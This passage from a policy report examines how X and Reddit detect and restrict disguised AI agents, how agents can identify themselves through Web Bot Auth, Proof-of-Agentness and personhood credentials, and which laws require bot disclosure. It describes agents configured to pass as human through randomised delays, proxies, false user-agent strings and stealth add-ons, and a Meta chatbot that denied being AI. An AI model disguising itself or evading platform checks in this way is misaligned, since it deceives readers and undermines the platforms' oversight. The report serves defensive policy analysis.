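Neither company mentions timing jitter or residential proxies in these rules. But X's ban on hiding a bot's identity is broad enough to cover either one when an operator uses it as a disguise. Reddit also forbids masking how or why someone is accessing its data, which would probably cover a false user-agent string.

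Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that a person who submits a language model's post by hand does not break Reddit's site-wide rules. Reddit's general rule therefore depends on who operates the account. That is easier to enforce than a rule about who wrote the text, because AI-text detectors make many mistakes. Individual communities can be stricter, and r/changemyview bans AI comments.

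### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose the owner of a small software firm asks an agent to answer strangers' questions about email. The agent must use the owner's personal account and vary the delays between replies so that the replies do not look automated.

On X, the request breaks the rules even without the delays, because the strangers have not invited a reply and the owner has no approval for an AI reply bot. The owner could permanently lose the account if the agent uses a browser, and X may automatically block the replies if it uses the API. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that X began restricting automated replies through its API in February 2026, except for customers on its Enterprise plan.

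X might accept a narrower version of the request. The owner could get approval, open a separate labelled account, and let the agent reply once each time someone mentions that account. People would also need an easy way to opt out.

Reddit has no general ban on replying to strangers, and most of its conversations are between strangers. The main problem is running the agent from a personal account. The owner would have to register a separate account for the agent, accept the App label and follow each community's rules. If the agent posted nearly the same recommendation in many communities, Reddit could still treat the posts as spam.

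The random delays are harder to judge, because Reddit has no rule about how regularly an app must post. But the owner in this example uses them to stop Reddit from recognising the account as automated, so they would probably count as an attempt to get around its labels.

The owner could also have the agent draft answers, then read each one and post it by hand. The rules on automated accounts would probably not apply on either site, but the rules on spam would.

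### From suspicion to suspension

Reddit has explained its enforcement in more detail than X has. It announced its current approach on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land lists four measures from the post: labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, checks on suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting bots.

In a July 2026 post on using AI against spam, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, Reddit says it looks for warning signs at sign-up, then uses language models to find coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype" that its older systems missed. The speed at which an account posts can also raise suspicion, according to Novaknown.

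Reddit then asks for evidence that a person is behind the account. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* names Face ID and passkeys as the first methods. A passkey is a login credential stored on the user's phone or computer and usually unlocked with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Reddit may restrict accounts that do not pass.

This check shows that someone was present at the device, but not that the same person writes the account's posts. Novaknown argues, probably correctly, that the accounts in the University of Zurich experiment would have passed because each had a researcher behind it. Novaknown adds that Reddit allows people to write with AI, but the Zurich system also partly automated the posting, so under the current rules those accounts would probably need App labels.

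The check is still useful against large networks because answering a thousand prompts takes real work, while answering one is only a small nuisance for someone with a single agent. Suspension alone is a weak deterrent because accounts are cheap. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents each in November 2026. At that price, replacing 100,000 of them would cost about $9,300.

An operator with a permitted use can register the account instead of proving that it is human. Reddit already labelled content that apps posted, and on 31 March 2026 it began labelling their profiles too, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

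In September 2026 Reddit stopped recommending posts and comments from accounts that have neither passed the check nor registered. Reddit does not have to establish first that an account is automated, so a person who ignores the prompt also loses readers. For some posts it removes as automated spam, Reddit also began showing visitors a notice that explains the reason.

The next month Reddit tested a milder measure against repetition. Under it, anyone who tries to post similar material in too many communities has to wait 12 hours. The rule applies to people and software alike, which seems reasonable because copied advertisements are a nuisance whoever posts them.

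For serious breaches of its *Responsible Builder Policy*, Reddit can withdraw an app's access to data and suspend the app's account, associated accounts and whole communities. X can hide an account's posts from search results or suspend the account. PiunikaWeb reported that in February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that X might suspend any account that had no human "tapping on the screen", along with associated accounts.

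Neither X's *Automation rules* nor Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* explains how to appeal. In its September announcement, Reddit offered an appeal to people it warns about false self-harm reports, but mentioned none for people whose posts it removes as automated.

### What the companies' figures measure

Reddit and X have both published large enforcement figures. Reddit's number of account removals comes from Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*, and the other Reddit figures in the table come from its July post. For X, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports what the company told British MPs about 2024, and *X may continue its ban wave* (Roboin, 2026) relays a figure from Bier. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) covers a July campaign during which X posted updates for 24 hours.

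| Company | When | The company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | March 2026 | 100,000 accounts removed a day, on average |
| Reddit | July 2026 | 23 million views of spam blocked a day |
| Reddit | July 2026 | About 25,000 additional spam posts and comments caught a day |
| X | 2024 | 800 million accounts suspended for manipulation and spam |
| X | April 2026 | 208 bots suspended a minute |
| X | July 2026 | 42,000 accounts caught in one sweep |

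The 23 million figure counts views, not posts or bots. PPC Land explains that it refers to content Reddit would otherwise have shown to users, so it must rest on an estimate of how many people would have seen each post. One popular post could account for thousands of views.

The 25,000 posts and comments a day are what Reddit's new systems catch in addition to what earlier methods caught. Reddit's users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. If that rate continued, the additional catch was about 0.2% of all posts and comments. This could be a large or small share of the spam that earlier methods missed, depending on how much Reddit still misses.

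Reddit also reports that users' exposure to spam fell by about 20% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter. But the figure counts only spam that Reddit eventually recognises, so measured exposure could fall while the number of disguised agents rises.

Deccan Chronicle presented the July announcement as a crackdown on AI marketing, but the figures do not list marketing separately, so they do not show how many planted recommendations Reddit found. The same month, Reddit began to let more businesses apply for a checkmark that confirms their identity. This gives honest brands an open way to join discussions, but a company that wants its advertisement to look like a customer's opinion has little reason to apply.

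X's figures are hard to reconcile. The 800 million suspensions it reported for 2024 average about 1,500 a minute, roughly seven times the rate that Bier announced in April 2026. At the 2024 rate, X would have suspended 42,000 accounts in less than half an hour. The April figure may cover only one type of bot, while the 2024 total may include accounts that X stopped at sign-up. Without definitions of what each figure counts, readers cannot tell whether enforcement has become stricter or weaker.

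Outsiders have limited means of checking how platforms enforce their rules. X, in its list of restricted uses, bars developers from using its API to measure spam on the site for benchmarking or competitive purposes, except where its rules permit. It has separate provisions for some non-commercial research under EU law.

The published figures also do not show how many people the companies suspended by mistake. Reddit claimed in a July post that false positives had fallen by more than 40%, but that figure covers the removal of hateful and violent content. The post gives neither the original error rate nor any rate for bot detection.

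### Anonymity and proof of a person

Many people use Reddit because they can discuss an illness, a debt or a violent partner without giving their names. In *Reddit Wants to Verify You Are Human*, Lakhani (2026) argues that the plan to verify users seriously threatens this anonymity. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in the March announcement that the aim is to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is".

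The reply is fairly convincing for passkeys, because unlocking a phone does not give Reddit the user's name. Other methods require more trust. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that some users may have to show government ID because of age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some American states. Reddit says it will use systems that hide users' identities from it, but users then have to trust the company that checks their documents.

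Reddit also has to balance privacy against effectiveness. If it does not know who passed a check, it cannot easily tell whether one person has passed it for 50 accounts. A system that limited each person to one account would be much harder for operators to defeat, but it would prevent people from keeping a separate account for a sensitive subject, and a leak from it could do more damage. Reddit is right to begin with the less intrusive check, even though some operators will get past it.

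### The dispute over API access

Reddit has been closing its official routes for automation for several years. In June 2023, thousands of its communities shut down temporarily to protest new charges for outside apps, according to Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). The protesters worried about losing moderation and accessibility tools. In late 2025, Reddit stopped letting developers create their own API keys. In May 2026, it announced it would end a free way to download data without an account, citing scraping and abuse by bots and agents, according to Tech for Dev.

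Reddit planned to stop accepting requests for public API access on 31 October 2026 and to end all remaining access in March 2027. Operators of permitted bots are to move to its Developer Platform. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has set up a $1 million programme to help with the move.

Critics argue that closing an API pushes honest operators towards browser automation. Savannah Feder said Astral's marketing agent used a browser because of API restrictions. Closing an API can also make enforcement harder, because a tool that uses the API identifies itself with a registered code, while the same tool in a browser may look like any other visitor.

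Operators can also have a person publish each post. After Postpone, a company that schedules social media posts, lost its API access in November 2025, it began notifying customers when a post was due so that they could publish it themselves. The company says this takes about 20 seconds. Manual publishing works for someone who posts once a day, but not for a bot that answers questions all night.

Reddit has a good reason to want automation where it can see and control it, and a commercial reason too, since Google reportedly pays it $60 million a year for its content. The new platform will not replace everything. Reddit scheduled its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts, to end on 13 November 2026, and it offers no replacement to people who use them outside communities they moderate. Some of these people may turn to browser automation, but neither Feder's explanation nor Postpone's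 experience shows how many. The closures may still reduce abuse overall if they stop more scrapers than they push to browser automation.

### The platforms' own AI

Reddit restricts other people's agents while expanding its own use of AI. Its Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks a community's rules, and Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. X bans developers from using its data to train AI models but makes an exception for Grok, its own model. According to Montti, some of the spammers in the July campaign were using Grok.

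This looks like a double standard to critics. The companies can reply that a moderation system, unlike a disguised agent, does not pose as a member of the community. This is a good defense of Rules Hub, though moderators still need to be able to correct its mistakes. It does not justify the exception for Grok, which has nothing to do with disguise and gives X an advantage over other AI developers.

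### Real users caught by enforcement

Stricter enforcement on X has brought complaints from people who say they are not bots. In March 2026, a wave of suspensions for "inauthentic" behaviour puzzled many users. In May, PiunikaWeb reported that X was blocking some users for automated or malicious activity, and one of them thought this was happening mainly to very active accounts. X may be flagging real people by mistake, but these complaints don't show how often, and some of the people complaining may have used automation.

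Scheduling tools create a similar risk on Reddit. Postpone, which sells a product that avoids automatic posting, argues that these tools can look like spam bots because software submits the post in both cases. It also claims that Reddit would rather flag a real person than miss a bot. Postpone benefits from this warning, but its technical point is sound. Even a low error rate can affect many people on a large site, as calculated earlier.

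Wrongly flagging a person should usually do less harm on Reddit than on X, because Reddit lets a suspected account prove that it is human, while Bier warned of suspension without mentioning such a check. The people most at risk on Reddit are those who cannot use a passkey or who distrust the request. Reddit could help them by waiting a few days before it limits an account's reach. It could also publish the share of challenged accounts that pass the check, which would give a first indication of how often it flags people wrongly, although some bot operators would pass too.

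## How an agent can identify itself to a website

An operator who has no reason to hide an agent can have it identify itself to the website. Methods of identification range from easy to very hard for an impostor to copy. Most are visible only to the site's software, so people reading a forum never see them.

### Names, addresses and labels

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to send a truthful user-agent string. OpenAI gives its crawlers separate names, such as OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot for model training, so a site can allow one and block the other. But the string is easy to fake, and a scraper can call itself GPTBot.

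A developer can help websites verify an agent's name by publishing the IP addresses that its agents use, as the developers of seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index did. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the site sends its reply to whoever holds the address. Google added the addresses of its user-triggered agents to its documentation in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

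Published addresses have drawbacks too. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) points out that many companies rent addresses from the same cloud provider, so it can be unclear which one sent a request. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. The method also fails for agents that connect from their users' homes. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* cautions that an address on the company's list identifies OpenAI's network, not a particular user.

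Someone reading a forum sees neither the name nor the address, so they need a label on the account, like those that X and Reddit require. How reliable the label is depends on how the platform assigns it. A platform can automatically label every account that posts through its API, but if it leaves labelling to operators, the dishonest ones will skip it.

### Web Bot Auth step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing each request with a code that an impostor cannot forge. OpenAI uses it for the cloud browser in ChatGPT. When that browser visits a shoe shop, for example, the process works like this:

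1. Beforehand, OpenAI generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them.
2. OpenAI publishes the public key at a standard address on chatgpt.com.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the private key. The signed part must include the shop's web address, the location of OpenAI's public key, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
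4. The shop, or a service such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed part or used a different private key.
5. The shop decides whether to admit the agent, limit its requests, charge it or refuse it.

In August 2025 Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent that carried an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. A site that checked only this string would have classified the agent as a human visitor. The request also carried a signature that pointed to chatgpt.com and expired after an hour.

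Expiry matters because anyone who obtains a copy of a signed request can send it again. If the signature covers only the shop's address, the copied signature works for every page on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that agents also sign the page address and the type of request, and that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The signature does not cover the text of a comment or order unless the agent also signs a code computed from that text. Without that code, a signature shows that OpenAI's software signed a request to the forum, but not which comment it posted.

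The check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the site holding the public key is offline. Meunier and Major advise shops to keep this outcome separate from a failed check. They also warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, because most requests, including those from people, are unsigned. A shop that treated every unsigned visitor as a disguised bot would block nearly all its customers.

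A site can charge for access by answering a request with a price instead of the page. Cloudflare has tested this with some customers since July 2025. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a public file in which any site could set different terms for different purposes. In one example, search engines and agents read articles for free, while a company collecting training data pays $0.002 per request. Chowdhury's prototype checks signatures and terms on the site's own server, without a company like Cloudflare in between, and adds 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request.

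### The state of the standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, created a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to submit the main specification for approval by April 2026. It missed that date and did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as a working draft until 1 September, and details may still change. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and both companies have a commercial interest in how sites admit agents.

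Companies are already using the draft version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists four services that check OpenAI's signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel. The ticket seller SeatGeek built its own check. Early supporters quoted in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* include Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which run cloud browsers for agents, and the company behind the agent Goose.

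Google signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent, so a site that refused all unsigned requests under that name would block genuine Google agents. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings in addition to signatures.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. If the key belongs to OpenAI and nobody has stolen it, the request came from OpenAI's software. This is strong protection against impostors, but it provides little of what a shop would want to know about a customer.

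A valid signature does not show that the agent's user means well. A shopper and a thief with a stolen card could both use ChatGPT, and their requests would carry equally valid signatures. Cloudflare lists ChatGPT's agent as an "intermediary", meaning that many different people direct it. A site may trust OpenAI without trusting everyone who uses its product, a problem that Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls "transitive trust". Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the user, but the working group has ruled out authenticating users as part of this standard.

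A signature also does not show that the user authorised a purchase, or that what the agent writes is accurate. An agent can sign a statement of its purpose, but Chowdhury notes that the signature proves only who made the statement. If a company declares that it is fetching a page for search and then trains a model on it, the signed record does not prevent the training, but it helps the site hold the company to account later.

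A signature from an unfamiliar web address is worth even less, since an operator with a bad reputation can register a new address and start again. Cloudflare tries to deal with this by giving "Verified" status only to bots that identify themselves and behave well, for example by obeying robots.txt. If an organisation repeatedly breaks the rules, Cloudflare can withdraw the status from all its bots, which is a serious threat to OpenAI or Google but not to someone who runs one agent from a rented server.

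### Proof-of-Agentness

Some site operators welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk thousands of times at almost no cost. A signature does not distinguish agents from scripts, because a company can sign a script's requests with the same key it uses for its agent. In October 2026 Xu and Li proposed "Proof-of-Agentness", a way to check that a language model is taking part in a visit.

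The main test is roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse. The site's software fills a story template with random names and facts, then asks the visitor a question that requires understanding the story. Because the software generated the facts, it can calculate the answer without a language model. The stories in the experiment were between 591 and 1,090 words long.

Eight language models attempted the same 100 questions and got 96.5% right overall, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two scripts that matched words and simple patterns scored 21% and 4%. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and an average answer used 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

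The scripts were a weak check on the test, since a spammer could write one that calls a cheap language model for the test and does everything else itself. At a hypothetical price of $0.20 per million tokens, 100,000 tests would cost about $33. Xu and Li acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting what a visitor may do after each test, though frequent tests would also slow down honest agents.

Four classifiers also sorted the shopping-site visits described earlier by whether a person, bot or agent made them, without giving the visitor a test. Their average accuracy was 95.8%, though programs missing from the training data would probably be harder to sort.

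Proof-of-Agentness does little against disguised agents. An agent configured to pass as human has no reason to take a test for agents, and a person could also pass by reading the story and answering the question. The test is more useful to a service built for agents that needs to keep junk out of its queue.

### Proof that there is a unique person

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows a site that the holder is a real person and has not already used the token to open another account there. Reddit's current check requires only that a person be at the device.

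An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. It might examine identity documents, meet the applicant or scan the applicant's eyes. In a well-designed system, the holder can then prove to a site that the credential is valid without revealing a name. The credential produces a different code for each site, but the same code every time the holder uses it on that site. A forum can therefore spot a second account by the same person, but two forums cannot compare codes to find shared members.

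This could make large networks of fake accounts much more expensive, because 1,000 accounts would need about 1,000 credentials. Like Reddit's check, it would not show who writes the posts, and people could rent out their credentials, as some already do with LinkedIn accounts.

A credential system reduces privacy much more than Web Bot Auth does, because sites ask every human visitor to prove something, including people who have never used an agent. With Web Bot Auth's signatures, only the companies that run agents give up some anonymity. Meunier and Major even advise against tying a signing key to an individual person, because sites could use the key to track that person.

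The issuer must also keep some record of who has a credential so that it can refuse to issue a second one. If the design is poor, or if the issuer and a site combine their records, someone could link an anonymous post to a legal name. A person cannot replace a leaked eye scan, and people without documents may be unable to get a credential. A forum could reduce some of these effects by, for example, allowing three accounts per person or asking for a credential only before an account posts in bulk. For most small forums, labelled agents and ordinary moderation are a more proportionate first step.

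### Why honest operators lose

Every method an agent can use to identify itself is voluntary, and a site may refuse an agent that does so honestly. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, using the same software and connection and changing only the name in the user-agent string. Among sites that served the software when it identified itself as Chrome, 21% refused it as ChatGPT-User and 26% as GPTBot. Only 0.5% refused it as Firefox, and 5.7% refused it under the name of an unknown research bot. An operator could conclude that almost any other name is better than a well-known AI name.

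The sites had some justification for refusing these requests, which were fake and came from a university rather than from OpenAI's addresses. The researchers then had Anthropic's real page-fetching tool request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%, for reasons such as robots.txt, while the sites blocked only 2%.

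Chen and colleagues conclude that sites and agents need verifiable identity, and recommend signed requests. Their result supports verification in general, but they did not test signatures. The genuine tool differed from the imitation in its IP address and its software, and it only read pages. Sites might treat an agent that tries to buy something differently. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's Turnstile stopped ChatGPT's agent, which signs its requests, but let OpenClaw through.

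In a hypothetical example, an agent visits 100 shops, and its operator earns $1 from each shop that serves it. The operator can declare the agent or disguise it, and the shops catch 10% of disguised agents.

| The shops' policy | Operator earns by declaring | Operator earns by disguising |
|---|---|---|
| Block all declared agents | $0 | $90 |
| Admit 80% of declared agents | $80 | $90 |
| Admit 80%, and each disguised agent caught costs its operator a further $2 | $80 | $70 |
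| Admit 95%, with no further penalty | $95 | $90 |

Under the first policy, better detection would not make honesty more profitable than disguise. Even if the shops caught 90% of disguised agents, those agents would earn $10 and honest ones would earn nothing. Detection and penalties can't do much good until shops admit declared agents.

Cloudflare's recent defaults discourage operators from identifying their agents. For sites that join after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). The block can affect only agents that Cloudflare recognises, so it gives operators a reason to disguise theirs. Site owners have a legitimate complaint, because advertisers pay to reach people, but charging agents a small fee would compensate the sites and give operators less reason to hide their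 agents.

Sites can also reward agents that identify themselves. Under Chowdhury's proposal, only signed agents could buy paid articles or use their user's subscription. Small operators would need access on the same terms as large ones. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, but if sites admit only agents on Cloudflare's list, Cloudflare decides who can run an agent on those sites. The IETF group plans to examine such effects on the openness of the web.

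Better terms would help most with agents that shop, search or read for a user. They would not persuade marketers to declare the agents they use to plant fake recommendations.

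## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

Operators who profit from disguising their bots have little reason to disclose them voluntarily, so some lawmakers have made disclosure compulsory. The two most relevant laws are California's bot law, which applies to whoever uses a bot, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies mainly to the company that develops one. Neither law mentions bot detection, so an agent that hides from a site's software but tells readers it is a bot may comply with both. An operator can also break California's law without trying to evade detection, by using an undisclosed bot to deceive customers or voters.

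### California's bot law

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019. Its central provision is the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, which makes using a bot illegal only if all of these conditions are met:

- The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
- Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
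- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Under the law, a bot is an automated account whose online activity is entirely or almost entirely "not the result of a person". An account fits this definition if an agent drafts and submits nearly every comment, but probably not if the owner writes a third of the posts by hand. An operator could argue that every post results from the person who wrote the agent's instructions, but that reading would exempt almost all bots.

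The third condition is the hardest to prove. Suppose an agent posing as a shop owner writes that a newsletter service doubled its sales. Both the identity and the claim are false. If the agent instead writes only, and truthfully, that the service costs $10 a month, it misleads readers about who is speaking but perhaps not about the content. A prosecutor could argue that a recommendation implies something about who is making it. That argument is reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

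Evidence of evasion would help establish the second condition, intent to mislead readers about the bot's identity. For example, if an agent was told to vary its delays so that readers wouldn't suspect it was a bot, that instruction is good evidence of such intent, but it doesn't show that the message itself was false.

An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and designed to inform the people the bot deals with. X's "Automated" label would probably qualify, but a truthful user-agent string would not, because readers never see it. The law is less clear about labelled bots that deny being bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites a test by WIRED in which a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi insisted there was "No AI here", although Meta labelled its messages as AI-generated. The label might protect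 Meta under the current law, unless a court decided that the denial made the disclosure unclear.

California's bot disclosure law does not specify who enforces it or set a penalty. Prosecutors can probably use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. People who have lost money can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only for repayment or a court order. That law is easier to apply to a software company than to a volunteer's election bot, which may not count as a business practice. There appears to be no public record of the bot law being enforced.

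California's law requires bots to disclose themselves only under certain conditions about intent and purpose. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) describes it much more broadly, as covering any bot that communicates with a person in California. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, would have come close to that description by dropping the conditions. It would have required any bot communicating autonomously to identify itself at first contact, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead people about what it was. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

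AB 410 would also have redefined a bot as an account or application that could pass as human and whose output comes from generative AI. That definition would have excluded simple reply bots that fill in templates, which the existing law covers.

Microsoft supported the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. But a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, which is the bill's last recorded action. No other amendment to the bot law appears to have passed either.

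### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between "providers", who develop an AI system and offer it or put it to use under their own name, and "deployers", who use a system professionally. For agents, these are usually the developer and the operator, though a company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

The European Commission's text of *Article 50* places the main duty on the developer, who must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

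The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents that comment on forums, listing "AI bots on social networks and media" among their examples. A single exchange with a person is enough for the obligations to apply, even if the agent starts it. Under the guidelines, a developer that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

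The duty does not apply when a person properly reviews the AI's text and sends it, so it would not cover the Kenyan operator who apparently pasted Claude's posts into X by hand. An agent is not exempt merely because a person could step in. Notifications like those Soerensen received for each comment would therefore not be enough.

The guidelines require a disclosure that people can notice at their first contact with the agent. A line in the terms of service or a mark that only software can read is not enough. The agent must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. The exception for agents that are obviously AI applies only when "almost no doubt" remains, so an agent configured to look human could not rely on it.

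A research exemption may cover some disguised agents. The guidelines' example is a system that scientists build only to test whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. An experiment like the University of Zurich's might qualify if the researchers had built the system solely for research, though data-protection law and ethical rules would still apply.

#### When the operator removes the disclosure

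The Commission expects developers to ensure, throughout a product's life and whoever uses it, that people are informed they are dealing with an AI. A developer is therefore probably in breach if its agent stops introducing itself as an AI when a customer, such as a marketing firm, tells it to.

The marketing firm may have no duty under this part of Article 50, even though the deception was its idea. But it could become a provider by modifying the system and using it under its own name. The guidelines' example of a modification is adding new training data, and they do not address whether new standing instructions would be enough. This gap is serious because most operators would use instructions to disguise an agent.

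Article 50 also covers open-source agents such as OpenClaw, because the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to it. However, the guidelines exclude free, open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. Many of the stealth add-ons on ClawHub are instructions and program files for an existing agent, so they probably fall outside Article 50.

#### The operator's own duties

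Operators must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health and consumer safety. They must also label deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for genuine.

The guidelines exempt ordinary advertising text from labeling, but the exemption does not cover advertisements that make health or safety claims. A planted comment about a peptide's health benefits would probably need a label, while a comment praising newsletter software would not.

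The text needs no label if a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A covert marketer would find this exception hard to use, because under the guidelines the responsible person or company should publish their identity and contact details.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity have none of these duties. Under the guidelines, an activity is professional if it regularly brings in money or forms part of someone's trade or job. The exemption covers only the individual user, so the agent's developer must still build in disclosure.

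#### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It also requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave developers of products already on the market until 2 December to add these marks. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies.

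National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the agent and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's agent.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

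The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), published in July, the guidelines would apply only after they were formally adopted in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

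### Other disclosure laws

Many newer American laws concern chatbots that people choose to talk to. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Users harmed by a breach of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human. These laws would rarely apply to an agent on a forum, because its readers have not chosen to talk to a chatbot.

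Laws on consumer transactions apply somewhat more broadly. Maine requires clear notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The law does not require proof of intent, and its wording is broad enough to include a seller's agent on social media. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its AI only when a customer clearly asks, but it has stricter rules for high-risk conversations in licensed professions.

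China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply most directly to social media. AI services must label the text they generate, people who post it must declare it, and platforms must look for unlabelled material. The rules also ban maliciously removing or hiding labels, and supplying tools for doing so. This is closer to a ban on evasion than anything in Article 50, but it protects only labels on content, and the rules do not require anyone to disclose that software runs an account.

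South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell their users about it and label its output. Someone who only uses such a product to write posts generally has no duty under the Act.

| Law | Who must disclose | Does it reach social media accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Yes, for deceptive sales or election messages |
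| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly the developer | Yes |
| Maine's chatbot law | Whoever uses the chatbot in trade | Probably, when it deals with consumers |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | The business, usually only when asked | Perhaps, in a consumer transaction |
| California's SB 243 and New York's companion law | The chatbot service | Rarely |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, people who post, and platforms | Yes, for AI-generated content |
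| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company offering the AI | Only indirectly, through labels on output |

This list is incomplete. State legislatures were considering more chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

### Laws against ticket bots and fake reviews

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, applies whether or not a bot identifies itself. It bans getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also bans reselling tickets if the reseller knows, or should know, that someone obtained them this way.

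The BOTS Act is the clearest American ban on evading a website's controls, but it covers only tickets for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. An agent that evades a purchase limit on scarce shoes does not violate it. The ban also applies to people who get around the controls by hand, and it exempts research into security flaws.

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforce the Act. In its first cases under the Act, in January 2021, the FTC accused three ticket brokers of using automated software, hidden IP addresses and accounts in false names to buy more tickets than the limits allowed. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount.

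The FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, selling or buying testimonials that misrepresent whether the customer exists or has used the product. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes and views, including those generated by bots, if the buyer knows or should know they are fake and uses them to exaggerate its influence for a commercial purpose.

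This rule is easier to apply to planted recommendations than a bot law is, because the FTC does not have to prove that software wrote or posted them. A company that invents a satisfied customer breaks the rule whether an employee or an agent types the comment. The customer would still be invented if the account were labelled as automated, although the label might make readers less likely to believe the claim.

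The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers, so a marketing firm that has no duty under Article 50 could still break EU law by doing so.

### Free speech and anonymity

Bot-disclosure laws raise free-speech concerns in the United States because they make people say something they would prefer to leave out. For example, if an artist runs an account that posts as a lighthouse keeper, a label on every post would reveal how the work was made and might spoil it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed an early version of California's bill that would have covered bots regardless of their purpose. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it.

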